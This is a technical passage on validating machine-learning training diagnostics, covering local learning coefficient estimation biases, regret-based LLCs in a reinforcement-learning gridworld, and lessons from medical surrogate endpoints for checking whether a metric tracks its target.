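The estimator subtracts the loss at the current weights, on the assumption that no nearby weights do better. A single weight shows what happens when that is false. Let the loss be ½(w − a)², with the current weight at 0, nβ = 100 and κ = 1. The minimum is at a, so a measures how far training on another objective has left the weight from the minimum of this loss. The sampled weights follow a normal distribution with mean 100a/101 and variance 1/101, which gives

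$$\hat\lambda = 50\left[\frac{1}{101} - a^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{101^2}\right)\right]$$

With a = 0, the estimate is 0.50, the correct value for a one-dimensional bowl. With a = 0.3, it is −4.0. The sampler has moved to the minimum near 0.3, where the loss is lower than at the current weight, so the average change in loss is negative. An LLC cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is a clear sign of a problem.

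However, there can be a problem even when the estimate is positive. The last column adds 20 more weights that are still at their own minima.

| Distance to the minimum, a | Loss at the current weight | Estimate, one weight | Estimate, 21 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 10.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | −1.5 | 8.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | −4.0 | 5.9 |

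Every row has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so sharpness would correctly show no change. But someone who plotted the last column over a training run would see the LLC fall by almost half and could easily conclude that the model was becoming simpler.

The error is about nβ times the loss that the sampler can recover. Suppose post-training has raised web-text perplexity by 5%, which adds about 0.05 nats per token to the loss. If the sampler undoes that rise at nβ = 1,000, the estimate will be about 50 too low.

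A stronger pull toward the current weights does not solve the problem. With κ = 10,000, the estimate at a = 0.3 is only slightly negative (−0.08). But the sampler then barely moves, so the estimate at a = 0 is 0.005 instead of 0.50.

### The LLC of a reinforcement learner's regret

A better-matched alternative is to measure the geometry of the objective that reinforcement learning does optimize. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, published in January, define the LLC for a policy's regret, its shortfall from the best achievable return. Their theory concerns an idealized Bayesian learner. After n episodes, it favors the policy with the lowest value of

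$$n \times \text{regret} + \lambda \ln n$$

Early on, a simple policy can therefore beat a better but more complex one. If the complex policy has 0.1 less regret and an LLC that is 10 higher, the learner switches to it after about 650 episodes. The theory assumes that an optimal policy almost always earns the optimal return, which excludes most environments that involve chance. The researchers tested the prediction by experiment because it is an open question whether ordinary policy-gradient training behaves like this idealized learner.

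The experiments used a small network trained to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Training typically went through three phases, with sudden changes between them. The table gives averages for 25 runs.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
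|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 29.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can | 125.5 | 46.5 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.3 | 84.7 |

At each transition, regret dropped and the LLC jumped, as the theory predicts. The average LLC and regret for the three phases did not lie on a straight line, so the LLC was not just regret on another scale. The LLC also fell gradually during the second half of phases 2 and 3, when regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network finding simpler ways to represent the same policy.

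Their advice on settings includes the sliding problem described above. If the sampler spends much of its time at lower regret than the starting weights, it is in effect training the model. A second problem is that regret has a maximum, so a sampler that moves too far reaches policies that are all about equally bad, and their regret contains little information about the original policy. The procedure also uses a lot of compute. Each estimate used five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes in total. This took about five GPU-hours per checkpoint, compared with about three for a complete training run.

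### Measuring under settings other than those used in training

Researchers sometimes want to use one loss to compare agents trained under different settings. Elliott and colleagues remark that this makes sense in their gridworld as long as the share of episodes with the cheese placed at random and the discount that favors quick success both stay strictly between 0 and 1. Changing these values within that range alters how much each mistake adds to the loss, but the set of optimal policies stays the same. The paper states that the sets of policies that make up the intermediate phases also stay the same.

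The researchers also tried a case outside these limits by measuring the LLC only on episodes with the cheese in the corner. The policies of phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret on these episodes, so regret alone cannot distinguish them. The transition between them was still often visible as a spike in the LLC or a change in its slope, but the estimates varied much more within and between runs. The signal may have survived because the weights in both phases are still at a minimum of the corner-only regret, so the sampler cannot move to lower regret. This suggests that an LLC measured on a different objective from the one being optimized can contain real information, but does not establish that its exact value is reliable.

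In a May 2026 follow-up, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues take a narrower view. They consider measurements under other settings interpretable once the agent has converged to an optimal policy. They call such measurements questionable earlier in training, and don't use them, because the weights may be near a minimum for the training settings but not for the others.

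A pretraining loss and an RLHF objective are very unlikely to meet the original condition. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of human text. With a KL penalty, the ideal RLHF policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here r is the reward and β is now the penalty's coefficient. Suppose the reference model gives one response 70% of the time and another 30%, and the reward model scores the second 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the ideal policy raises the second response from 30% to 76%. The two objectives agree only if the reward model gives the same score to every response the reference model might write.

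Because the two objectives apply to different inputs, a large enough model could in principle maximize reward on chat prompts while predicting web pages as well as before. Its weights would then be at a minimum of both losses, and an LLC measured on web text would be meaningful. The two losses would still share only some of their minima, because many models that predict web pages perfectly would answer chat prompts badly. In practice, the RLHF models in the Llama 2 and OLMo comparison described earlier had moved away from a good fit. No one has a list of intermediate phases for a language model that could be checked against both losses, either.

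Even when the training objective includes pretraining text, as InstructGPT's did, its minimum needn't be a minimum of the pretraining loss. The gradients of the two losses cancel there, but each can be nonzero, so the sampler can still lower the pretraining loss by moving to parameters where the reward is lower.

### Changing the data on purpose

A diagnostic can also use a different objective on purpose. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) restricts the estimator's sampler to the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and optionally replaces the training data with other text. This *refined LLC* measures how much information a component holds about a particular kind of data.

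The researchers measured refined local learning coefficients (LLCs) in a small two-layer transformer trained on next-token prediction. Two of its attention heads were induction heads, which continue patterns that have already appeared in the text. By the end of training, the two had nearly identical refined LLCs on the training data, but one had a clearly higher value on code, which suggested that it had specialized. To test this, the researchers disabled each head and found the passages where predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, these passages contained more punctuation and special characters.

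The data used to measure the refined LLC can also come from another model. To find out which heads stored simple word patterns, Wang and colleagues measured it on the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple patterns. At first the results resembled those on the full data, but they diverged around the stage when the larger model's heads began to coordinate across layers. By this measure, several heads lost information about simple patterns as they took on other roles.

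These experiments have the same weakness as other LLC estimates, since the weights may not be at a minimum of the new loss. Wang and colleagues say that during training the weights are unlikely to be at a minimum even of the training loss, and that there is no clear way to check. They trust the order of their estimates more than the values. The experiments are still informative because they address a narrow question about a component and include a check of the answer by another method.

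The May paper applies the same idea to the gridworld agent. A *susceptibility* measures how a component's refined LLC would change if one starting position became slightly more common. The calculation samples weights only under the original settings, then measures how regret in the component and the change in regret vary together, so it needs no separate sampling run for each starting position.

In phase 1, the mouse ignores what it sees, so we can't tell from its behavior how the network treats different positions. The susceptibilities nevertheless picked out a small group of positions near the top-left corner. When Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from training, only 67% of runs reached phase 3, compared with 91% of ordinary runs and 89% of runs with a matching group removed from the opposite corner. This is good evidence that the susceptibilities had identified positions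 that affect later learning.

Early in phase 3, the agent did equally well from every direction, but the susceptibilities separated some directions from others. Steering the agent away from the cheese by altering its activations was also harder in those directions. By the end of training, the susceptibilities had mostly merged, but the difference in how hard the agent was to steer remained. A team that relied on susceptibilities alone would have wrongly concluded that the agent had come to treat all directions alike.

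Different measures of geometry can also disagree when they use the same loss. During phase 3, the LLC fell steadily in ten runs, and its rank correlation with training time averaged −0.99. Its correlation with the average curvature of the regret was only 0.49, so one measure can't simply replace the other.

### Evidence from post-trained language models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published LLC estimate for a language model trained with RLHF, either for the pretraining loss or for regret. The May paper discusses such measurements only as future work. According to Elliott and colleagues, susceptibility estimates based on next-token loss have reached language models with over a billion parameters, and each sample takes roughly one forward pass. Regret takes much more compute because the policy has to generate responses and a reward model has to score them. The researchers expect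 to need a stand-in for regret that takes less compute, which would add another gap between the measurement and its target.

The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of measurement. Kalra and colleagues measured OLMo-2 before and during further training on next-token losses. The alphabetizing study mentioned earlier mapped reward and KL around its checkpoints but did not estimate an LLC. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) examines the singular values and singular vectors of language models' weight matrices after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Performance on unfamiliar problems fell during fine-tuning and recovered during reinforcement learning. Both shifts coincided with rotations of the singular vectors, while the singular values barely changed. Because this method does not depend on a loss, it avoids the mismatch, but it also doesn't show how much a change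 in the weights affects text prediction or reward.

A team that wants to log an LLC on pretraining text during reinforcement learning can test each estimate by running the sampler with its noise turned off, so that it only descends the pretraining loss from the current weights. Multiplying the fall in loss by nβ gives the amount by which this descent could have changed the estimate. In the one-weight example with a = 0.3, the loss falls by 0.045, and 100 × 0.045 = 4.5 is the full difference between 0.50 and −4.0. The relation is exact only when the loss has constant curvature, so in a real network a large value is a reason to discard the estimate rather than correct it.

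Checking for samples with a lower loss than the current weights is easier but less sensitive. With one weight and a = 0.05, 38% of samples have a lower loss, although the estimate is still positive. With the 20 extra weights, only about 1% do even at a = 0.3, because random movement in the other directions offsets the drop in loss from the slide.

If the team mainly wants to know whether the model still predicts web text well, it should plot the loss on that text, which takes less compute and is easier to interpret. Relative critical sharpness is more useful for choosing a learning rate or deciding how much pretraining text to mix in. To find out whether the policy is becoming simpler, the team needs the LLC of the current training objective, which is currently practical only in small models and simple environments.

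## Testing whether a diagnostic tracks its target

An LLC, a KL or a probe's AUC can be computed correctly and still may not track the quantity that matters. To find out whether it does, a team has to measure both on the same models. The procedure has six steps, and each involves a choice that affects the result.

1. Name the target and measure it directly on a few checkpoints. Choose the test and the number of prompts.
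2. Correlate the diagnostic with the target, within one run and across independent runs. Choose between these according to the decision the diagnostic will inform.
3. Put an interval around the correlation. Choose what counts as one independent observation.
4. Compare the two functions close to one set of weights. Choose the directions and distances.
5. Intervene, by changing the target while the diagnostic stays fixed and then the reverse. Choose changes that resemble what training does.
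6. Repeat the test under the conditions of use. Choose which conditions have to match.

A team can reasonably stop after the third step if it only wants a rough warning. It needs all six steps if it plans to penalize the diagnostic or use it to select checkpoints, because either use can break the correlation between the diagnostic and its target, even if that correlation held before.

### Measuring the target directly

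"Answer quality" is too vague to test. A more usable definition might be the share of held-out user prompts on which raters prefer the checkpoint's answer to the starting model's. The team should write this definition down before looking at any correlation. Otherwise it can keep trying definitions until one agrees with the diagnostic.

About ten checkpoints are enough for a first look if they differ in quality. Noise in the measured target limits how high the correlation can be. Suppose the true pass rates of the checkpoints have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the team measures each rate on 128 random prompts, the standard error is 4.4 points, and even a perfect diagnostic would correlate with the measured rates at only 0.67. With 1,024 prompts per checkpoint, it would correlate at 0.93.

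### Within one run and across runs

Most quantities drift during training, and two drifting series correlate even if they are unrelated. Suppose a diagnostic and a target both climb steadily from 0 to 9 over ten checkpoints, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The trend has a variance of 8.25 and the noise adds 1, so the expected correlation is about 8.25/9.25 = 0.89, entirely because both series rise over time.

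Subtracting each series' trend, or correlating the changes between neighboring checkpoints, brings the expected correlation between unrelated series down to about zero. But ten checkpoints give only nine changes, so chance will often produce a correlation of around 0.4 or -0.4. Removing the trend also removes any real relationship that appears only in the trends. A weak correlation between changes is therefore inconclusive, and the team needs other runs to settle the question.

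*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) optimizes prompts against a proxy score. It correlates the improvement in the proxy with the change in accuracy across 12 tasks, instead of across checkpoints. The correlation was statistically significant for Llama and Gemma models but not for Qwen. On one task, whose only answers were "True" and "False", the proxy improved a lot but accuracy hardly changed. Without that task and one other, the Qwen correlation became significant too. But dropping tasks after seeing the results makes a significant correlation easier to find, so the result on all 12 deserves more weight.

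Correlations within runs and across runs can even have opposite signs. Here are three invented runs with different learning rates.

| Learning rate | KL at three checkpoints, nats | Answer quality at the same checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1, 2, 3 | 60, 62, 64 |
| Medium | 4, 5, 6 | 57, 59, 61 |
| High | 7, 8, 9 | 54, 56, 58 |

The correlation between KL and quality is 1 within each run but −1 across the three final checkpoints. Pooling all nine points gives −0.61, which describes neither relationship. A team needs the within-run correlation to decide when to stop a run and the across-run correlation to choose a learning rate.

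### What medicine learned about surrogate endpoints

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1980s. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as tumor shrinkage, that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion: a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. In practice, this requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome, so that if we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict that outcome.

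If a diagnostic tracks its target, the training recipe should not help predict the target once the diagnostic is known. The image-classifier experiment on forgetting came close to meeting this condition, because reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against forward KL. A team can check its own diagnostic by regressing the target on both the diagnostic and the recipe and seeing how much of the recipe's effect remains.

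Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, explain that this check is hard to pass convincingly because a remaining effect that isn't statistically significant may only mean that there were too few patients. An alternative is to report the proportion of the effect that the surrogate explains. If a new recipe raises quality by 5 points, and 1 point remains after adjusting for the diagnostic, the proportion is 80%. But the proportion is unstable when the total effect is small. If the total effect is 0.5 points and the adjusted effect is −0.5, the proportion is 200%. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

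Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, extended this work with two measures. One is the *patient-level* association between surrogate and outcome, adjusted for treatment. The other is the ratio of the treatment's effect on the outcome to its effect on the surrogate. A single trial provides only one such ratio, so it can't show whether the ratio would hold for another treatment. Later methods therefore combine many trials to estimate the *trial-level* association, which is the extent to which treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

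A measure can predict patients' outcomes even when a treatment's effect on the measure barely predicts its effect on those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Some have a pathological complete response, meaning that no cancer remains in the tissue surgeons remove. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had a 56% lower rate of events such as relapse or death. Yet a treatment's effect on complete responses explained only 3% of the variance in its effect on those events (95% interval 0% to 25%). In another breast cancer setting, disease-free survival passed both the patient-level and trial-level tests as a surrogate for overall survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.85.

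A surrogate can predict survival well among patients and fail across treatments because the same underlying factors affect both the surrogate and survival. A patient with a less aggressive tumor is more likely to respond completely and more likely to live long, whatever the treatment does. A treatment can also affect survival directly, for example through toxic side effects that the surrogate doesn't measure. Both problems have counterparts in training. A better base model may have lower perplexity and give better answers, even if lowering its perplexity further wouldn't improve them. A higher learning rate may damage a skill that is rarely needed to predict web text, so perplexity on that text would barely reflect the damage.

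| Medicine | Training |
|---|---|
| Patient | One trained model |
| Treatment | A change to the recipe, such as a new reward model |
| Trial | Several runs with the change and several without it |
| Patient-level association | Among models from one recipe, those with lower perplexity answer better |
| Trial-level association | Recipe changes that lower perplexity more improve answers more |

To estimate a trial-level association, the team needs more than five recipe changes, because five unrelated pairs of effects give an R² of 0.25 on average and above 0.77 one time in twenty. Molenberghs and colleagues had this problem with five schizophrenia trials. When they used the 176 investigators as units instead of the trials, the trial-level R² was consistently lower. They warn that a regression on five points may be overly optimistic, but many investigators had treated too few patients for the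 investigator-based estimate to be reliable either. Running more random seeds has a similarly limited benefit for a training team, because it makes each recipe's effect more precise without adding recipes.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect in several ways, one of which helps the team. The team can copy a checkpoint and train one copy with the change and one without, on the same prompts in the same order. A doctor can't give one patient both treatments and compare the results, so medical methods often rely on untestable assumptions about what would have happened under the other treatment.

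Other differences make the team's task harder. A trial may enroll hundreds of independent patients, while a team may have only three runs per recipe, and successive checkpoints of a run are more like repeated visits by one patient. The outcome is also less certain, because a judge of answer quality can share the diagnostic's errors, whereas death is unambiguous. Once someone adds the diagnostic to the objective, gradient descent optimizes it directly, which a drug doesn't do to a surrogate. A trial-level association measured before that change therefore offers less protection than it would in medicine.

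### How much a correlation from a few runs can show

For roughly normal data, a standard method for finding the interval around a correlation r from n independent runs is to convert it to

$$z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert back. With r = 0.5 and 17 runs, z is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.267, so the 95% interval for r is 0.03 to 0.79. The diagnostic could be nearly useless or very good. Raising the lower end to 0.3 would take about 70 runs.

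Malik and colleagues compared reward models across 17 PPO runs. In the nine runs with well-matched reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was −0.26, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.79 to 0.49, so these runs can't rule out that the benchmark is moderately useful. The correlation over all 17 runs depended heavily on one very bad run, so a team should also report its correlation without the most extreme point.

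Taking ten checkpoints from each of 17 runs gives 170 points but still only 17 independent runs. Treating the points as independent would make the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.5 too narrow, at 0.38 to 0.61. The team can instead estimate the interval by repeatedly drawing 17 whole runs at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the correlation each time.

A high rank correlation is enough for choosing between models, but not for predicting how good the chosen one will be. Kang and colleagues tested both uses on fine-tuned models that would then be trained with reinforcement learning. They fitted a line to half of the models, predicted the final scores of the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, pass@64 ranked the candidates slightly better than loss on held-out examples, but it explained less of the variance in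 their final scores, with an R² of 0.57 ± 0.32 compared with 0.79 ± 0.26 for the loss.

A fitted line also shows how much a diagnostic has to change before it reliably predicts a change in the target. Suppose that, across 20 recipe changes, accuracy on contract questions falls by 2 points for every extra 0.1 nats of loss on contracts, and that predictions are typically off by 1.5 points. The 95% range for a new recipe is then about ±3 points, so the loss has to rise by at least 0.15 nats before the team can confidently predict any drop in accuracy. Biostatisticians call this minimum the *surrogate threshold effect*, and it is a better alarm level than a round number.

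### Comparing the two functions around one checkpoint

A correlation across finished runs doesn't show whether the next update will move the diagnostic and the target in the same direction. To test that, the team can take one checkpoint, change its weights slightly in many ways, and compute both measures for each version on the same prompts. Ilyas and colleagues compared a surrogate objective with the true reward in this way and found that the two often stopped agreeing later in training, so the team should repeat the comparison at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint.

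The most important direction to test is that of the actual update, since training will follow it. A few random directions give a baseline. The distance moved along each direction also matters. In Ilyas and colleagues' maps, one unit in the random direction was typically about ten times as long as a full training step. *RLVR Reward Landscape* changed weights by up to 5% along each of two directions, which worked for sorting names. In early experiments on grade-school math with pass-or-fail rewards, the same range left most of the altered models with no reward. Such a map can't show whether two functions agree, because one of them is flat. A reasonable range moves the policy about as far, in KL divergence, as one to ten real updates do.

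Measuring the target also requires enough samples at every point. With the usual number of samples, Ilyas and colleagues found the reward landscape so jagged that they couldn't tell good points from bad ones. When they used many more samples, they found that the landscape was fairly smooth.

When both functions have gradients that the team can estimate, the cosine between the gradients summarizes their local agreement in one number. Noise pulls this cosine toward zero. To correct for it, the team can estimate each gradient twice from separate batches and measure how well the two estimates agree. If c_D is the cosine between the two estimates for the diagnostic, and c_Q the cosine for the target, then in a large model

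$$\text{true cosine} \approx \frac{\text{measured cosine}}{\sqrt{c_D\, c_Q}}$$

With a measured cosine of 0.2, c_D = 0.8 and c_Q = 0.2, the corrected cosine is 0.5. If c_Q is close to zero, the team needs more samples before it can conclude anything. Ilyas and colleagues ran this kind of check on ten repeated estimates from the same policy. They found that getting the estimates to agree closely would take many more samples than standard training uses.

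When a target has no convenient gradient, as with human ratings, the team can measure both the target and the diagnostic before and after a real update and compare the changes. This method also accounts for whatever the optimizer does to the gradient.

### Changing one and holding the other fixed

The best-known warning about surrogates comes from heart medicine. Molenberghs and colleagues report that irregular heartbeats are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the rate of death from cardiac complications. US regulators approved three drugs that suppressed these heartbeats because they believed that doing so would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief in heart attack survivors whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reports the final results for two of the drugs. After an average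 of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

In CAST, the surrogate responded to treatment, but the death rate more than doubled. No amount of observation of patients could have revealed this, because the question was what would happen when someone changed the surrogate. Statistical adjustment doesn't solve the problem either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that adjusting for a surrogate in a model is not the same as controlling it in an experiment, because the surrogate and the outcome may share causes.

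Adding a penalty on a diagnostic to the training objective may improve the diagnostic without improving its target. Suppose a team finds that runs with lower web-text perplexity give better answers, and adds pretraining text to the objective to lower it. Perplexity will probably fall, but the earlier correlation doesn't show whether answers will improve. To find out, the team needs to train from the same checkpoint with and without the added text, and compare the quality of the answers directly.

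Smaller interventions can test a diagnostic before anyone optimizes it.

| Diagnostic | Change it while the target stays fixed | Change the target while it stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Web-text perplexity | Divide the model's logits by a constant; the most likely token stays the same at every position | Fine-tune on wrong answers in one subject, mixing in enough web text to hold perplexity steady |
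| KL to the reference model | Train the policy to open every answer with the same harmless phrase | Train two policies to the same KL, one on the real reward and one on shuffled rewards |
| Reward-model accuracy | Add easy pairs to the test set | Squeeze the top scores together without changing their order, which slows learning |
| AUC of a frozen probe | Rotate the activations and adjust the weights around them so that outputs don't change | Train the model to comply with harmful requests, and compare versions with equal AUC |

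A diagnostic will miss some failures if it stays fixed while the target changes a lot, and it will raise false alarms if it changes while the target stays fixed. Either fault may be tolerable. A diagnostic that sometimes raises false alarms can still be a useful warning, but how rarely it raises them is not a reliable measure of how well training is going.

In their work on forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues intervened on KL by using low-KL "oracle" labels, and forgetting fell as predicted. They also tested whether reinforcement learning preserves old skills because it appeared to leave most weights unchanged. They repeated the training in a 32-bit number format instead of BF16, which can round very small updates away. The updates were no longer sparse, but performance stayed the same, so sparsity could not have been the cause.

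Interventions also have a weakness, which is that deliberate damage may not resemble the damage that training does. Any diagnostic may give different results for a model that learned wrong chemistry answers from a fine-tuning set and one that gradually lost its chemistry knowledge during reinforcement learning. Including a few real failures from old runs in the test is therefore worthwhile.

### Repeating the test under the conditions of use

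An association between two measures can weaken when practice changes. Buyse and colleagues describe an example in advanced colorectal cancer. When few later treatments were available, a drug's effect on the time until the cancer progressed predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. The link may have weakened because patients could receive more treatments after their cancer progressed.

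Training settings can affect how well a diagnostic tracks its target. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to test whether small models can rank datasets for a larger one. With small learning rates, the rankings correlated above 0.92 for all three architectures, and reducing the learning rate improved the rankings on nearly every measure. A team that tested this method at one learning rate and used it at another could easily choose the wrong data.

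The model family can matter as much as the settings. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, more fine-tuning examples raised the Mistral model's scores before and after reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 models' scores also rose substantially before reinforcement learning, but their scores afterward stayed about the same.

The test should therefore match the planned run in base model, objective, data, learning rate and how far the policy moves during training. If the full run is too expensive to repeat, the team can test at two smaller scales. If the correlation between the diagnostic and its target is weaker at the larger of the two, the team has a reason not to trust that correlation at full scale.

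Negative results, too, may not hold outside the setting in which they were found. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs tested in CAST, argues that doctors extended the trial's result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence. Similarly, a diagnostic that failed during supervised fine-tuning may still work during reinforcement learning.

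### When a controller holds the diagnostic steady

Some trainers adjust the KL penalty automatically to keep KL near a set value. Suppose each additional nat of KL lowers quality by 3 points, and other differences between runs change quality with a standard deviation of 2 points. If KL varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 nat, its correlation with quality is −0.83. If a controller reduces that variation to 0.05 nats, the correlation is −0.07. KL still affects quality as much as before, but it varies too little for the correlation to show the effect. With perfect control, KL would be constant and the correlation would be undefined.

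People can produce the same result without an automatic controller. Doctors may give stronger follow-up treatment to breast cancer patients who don't have a complete response. If that treatment works, Buyse and colleagues explain, the link between a drug's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival can disappear, even if the surrogate is on the causal path. Similarly, a team that lowers the learning rate whenever perplexity rises may find that perplexity no longer predicts the final result. Dropping the diagnostic for that reason would be a mistake, because the team's response to it may be preventing the damage.

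To test a controlled diagnostic, the team has to let it vary again, for example by running the controller with KL targets of 1, 2 and 4 nats and comparing quality. During ordinary runs, the team should log the penalty coefficient as well as KL. If the controller keeps raising the coefficient to hold KL at 2 nats, the reward is pulling the policy harder away from the reference policy, and the flat KL curve won't show it.

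### When the team selects by the diagnostic

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest diagnostic score selects for favorable measurement error as well as true quality. Suppose the checkpoints' true quality has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 1, and the diagnostic measures it with independent errors whose standard deviation is 2. The table gives averages for the checkpoint with the highest diagnostic score.

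| Checkpoints to choose from | Diagnostic score of the chosen one | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 62.6 | 60.5 |
| 20 | 64.2 | 60.8 |
| 100 | 65.6 | 61.1 |

With 20 checkpoints, the chosen one appears to be 4.2 points above average but is only 0.8 points above. Selection still helps a little, so the team can keep using it, but they have to score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts and report that score instead of the one used to select it.

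Selecting checkpoints by a diagnostic also distorts later tests of that diagnostic. If it correlates with quality at 0.7 across all checkpoints, the correlation among the top 10% by that diagnostic is only about 0.37. A team that measures quality only on checkpoints that passed could wrongly conclude that the diagnostic had stopped working. Measuring quality on a few rejected checkpoints as well avoids this mistake.

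The same bias affects the choice of diagnostic. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) computed 80 candidate metrics from the probabilities that 18 reasoning models gave to expert solutions, and compared them with the models' scores on six benchmarks. Ordinary loss on web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with those scores. The best of the 80 metrics reached 0.62 when chosen using all the results, but averaged 0.54 when chosen on four benchmarks and tested on the other two. In the same comparison, the best combination of three metrics fell from 0.88 to 0.78.

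Part of each drop may come from the researchers using only 60% of the models for selection. The held-out figures are still more reliable. If someone ranked 18 models on one benchmark with 80 independent, useless metrics, the best would typically have a correlation of about 0.55 with the scores. The metrics that Patel and colleagues tested overlap and had to work across several benchmarks, so chance can't explain their results as easily. But a team that tries dozens of diagnostics on one set of runs should expect the best one to look impressive even if none of them works.

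### Deciding what to do with a diagnostic

Before seeing the results, the team should decide how closely the diagnostic must track its target. Molenberghs and colleagues expect every decision to adopt a surrogate to involve clinical and other judgment, rather than rest on a fixed cutoff for R². A training team should consider how serious a mistake would be. A fairly weak diagnostic can be good enough if it only prompts someone to run more tests, but one used to decide which model to release has to be much better.

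| Result | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnostic predicts the target in new runs, and interventions move the two together | Keep it | Loss on contracts predicts contract accuracy in paired runs |
| It ranks models correctly, but its values have shifted | Recalibrate it | A frozen probe needs a new threshold after an update |
| It works only for some models, datasets or ranges | Restrict it to those | Held-out loss compares checkpoints fine-tuned on one dataset, but not on different ones |
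| It agrees with the target only through a shared trend, or fails the interventions that matter | Replace it | Plain loss on web text replaces an LLC estimated away from a minimum |

The interval will often be too wide to support any of these decisions. The team can then keep logging the diagnostic and collecting target measurements, but shouldn't use the diagnostic to stop runs or choose models.

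According to Buyse and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts complete responses in breast cancer as grounds for accelerated approval but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. A training team could likewise pause a run based on a moderately reliable diagnostic, since a pause is easy to undo, but require a direct measurement of the target before release.

The team should retest the diagnostic after changing the base model, the objective, the training data or the software that computes the diagnostic. It should also retest if the diagnostic moves outside the range covered in earlier tests, or when the team starts to penalize it, control it or select by it. Between tests, the team can measure the target on a random tenth of its checkpoints and compare the results with the diagnostic's predictions. If the 95% prediction ranges are still valid, there is only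 about a 9% chance that two or more of ten independent predictions will miss, so two misses are a good reason to repeat the full test.
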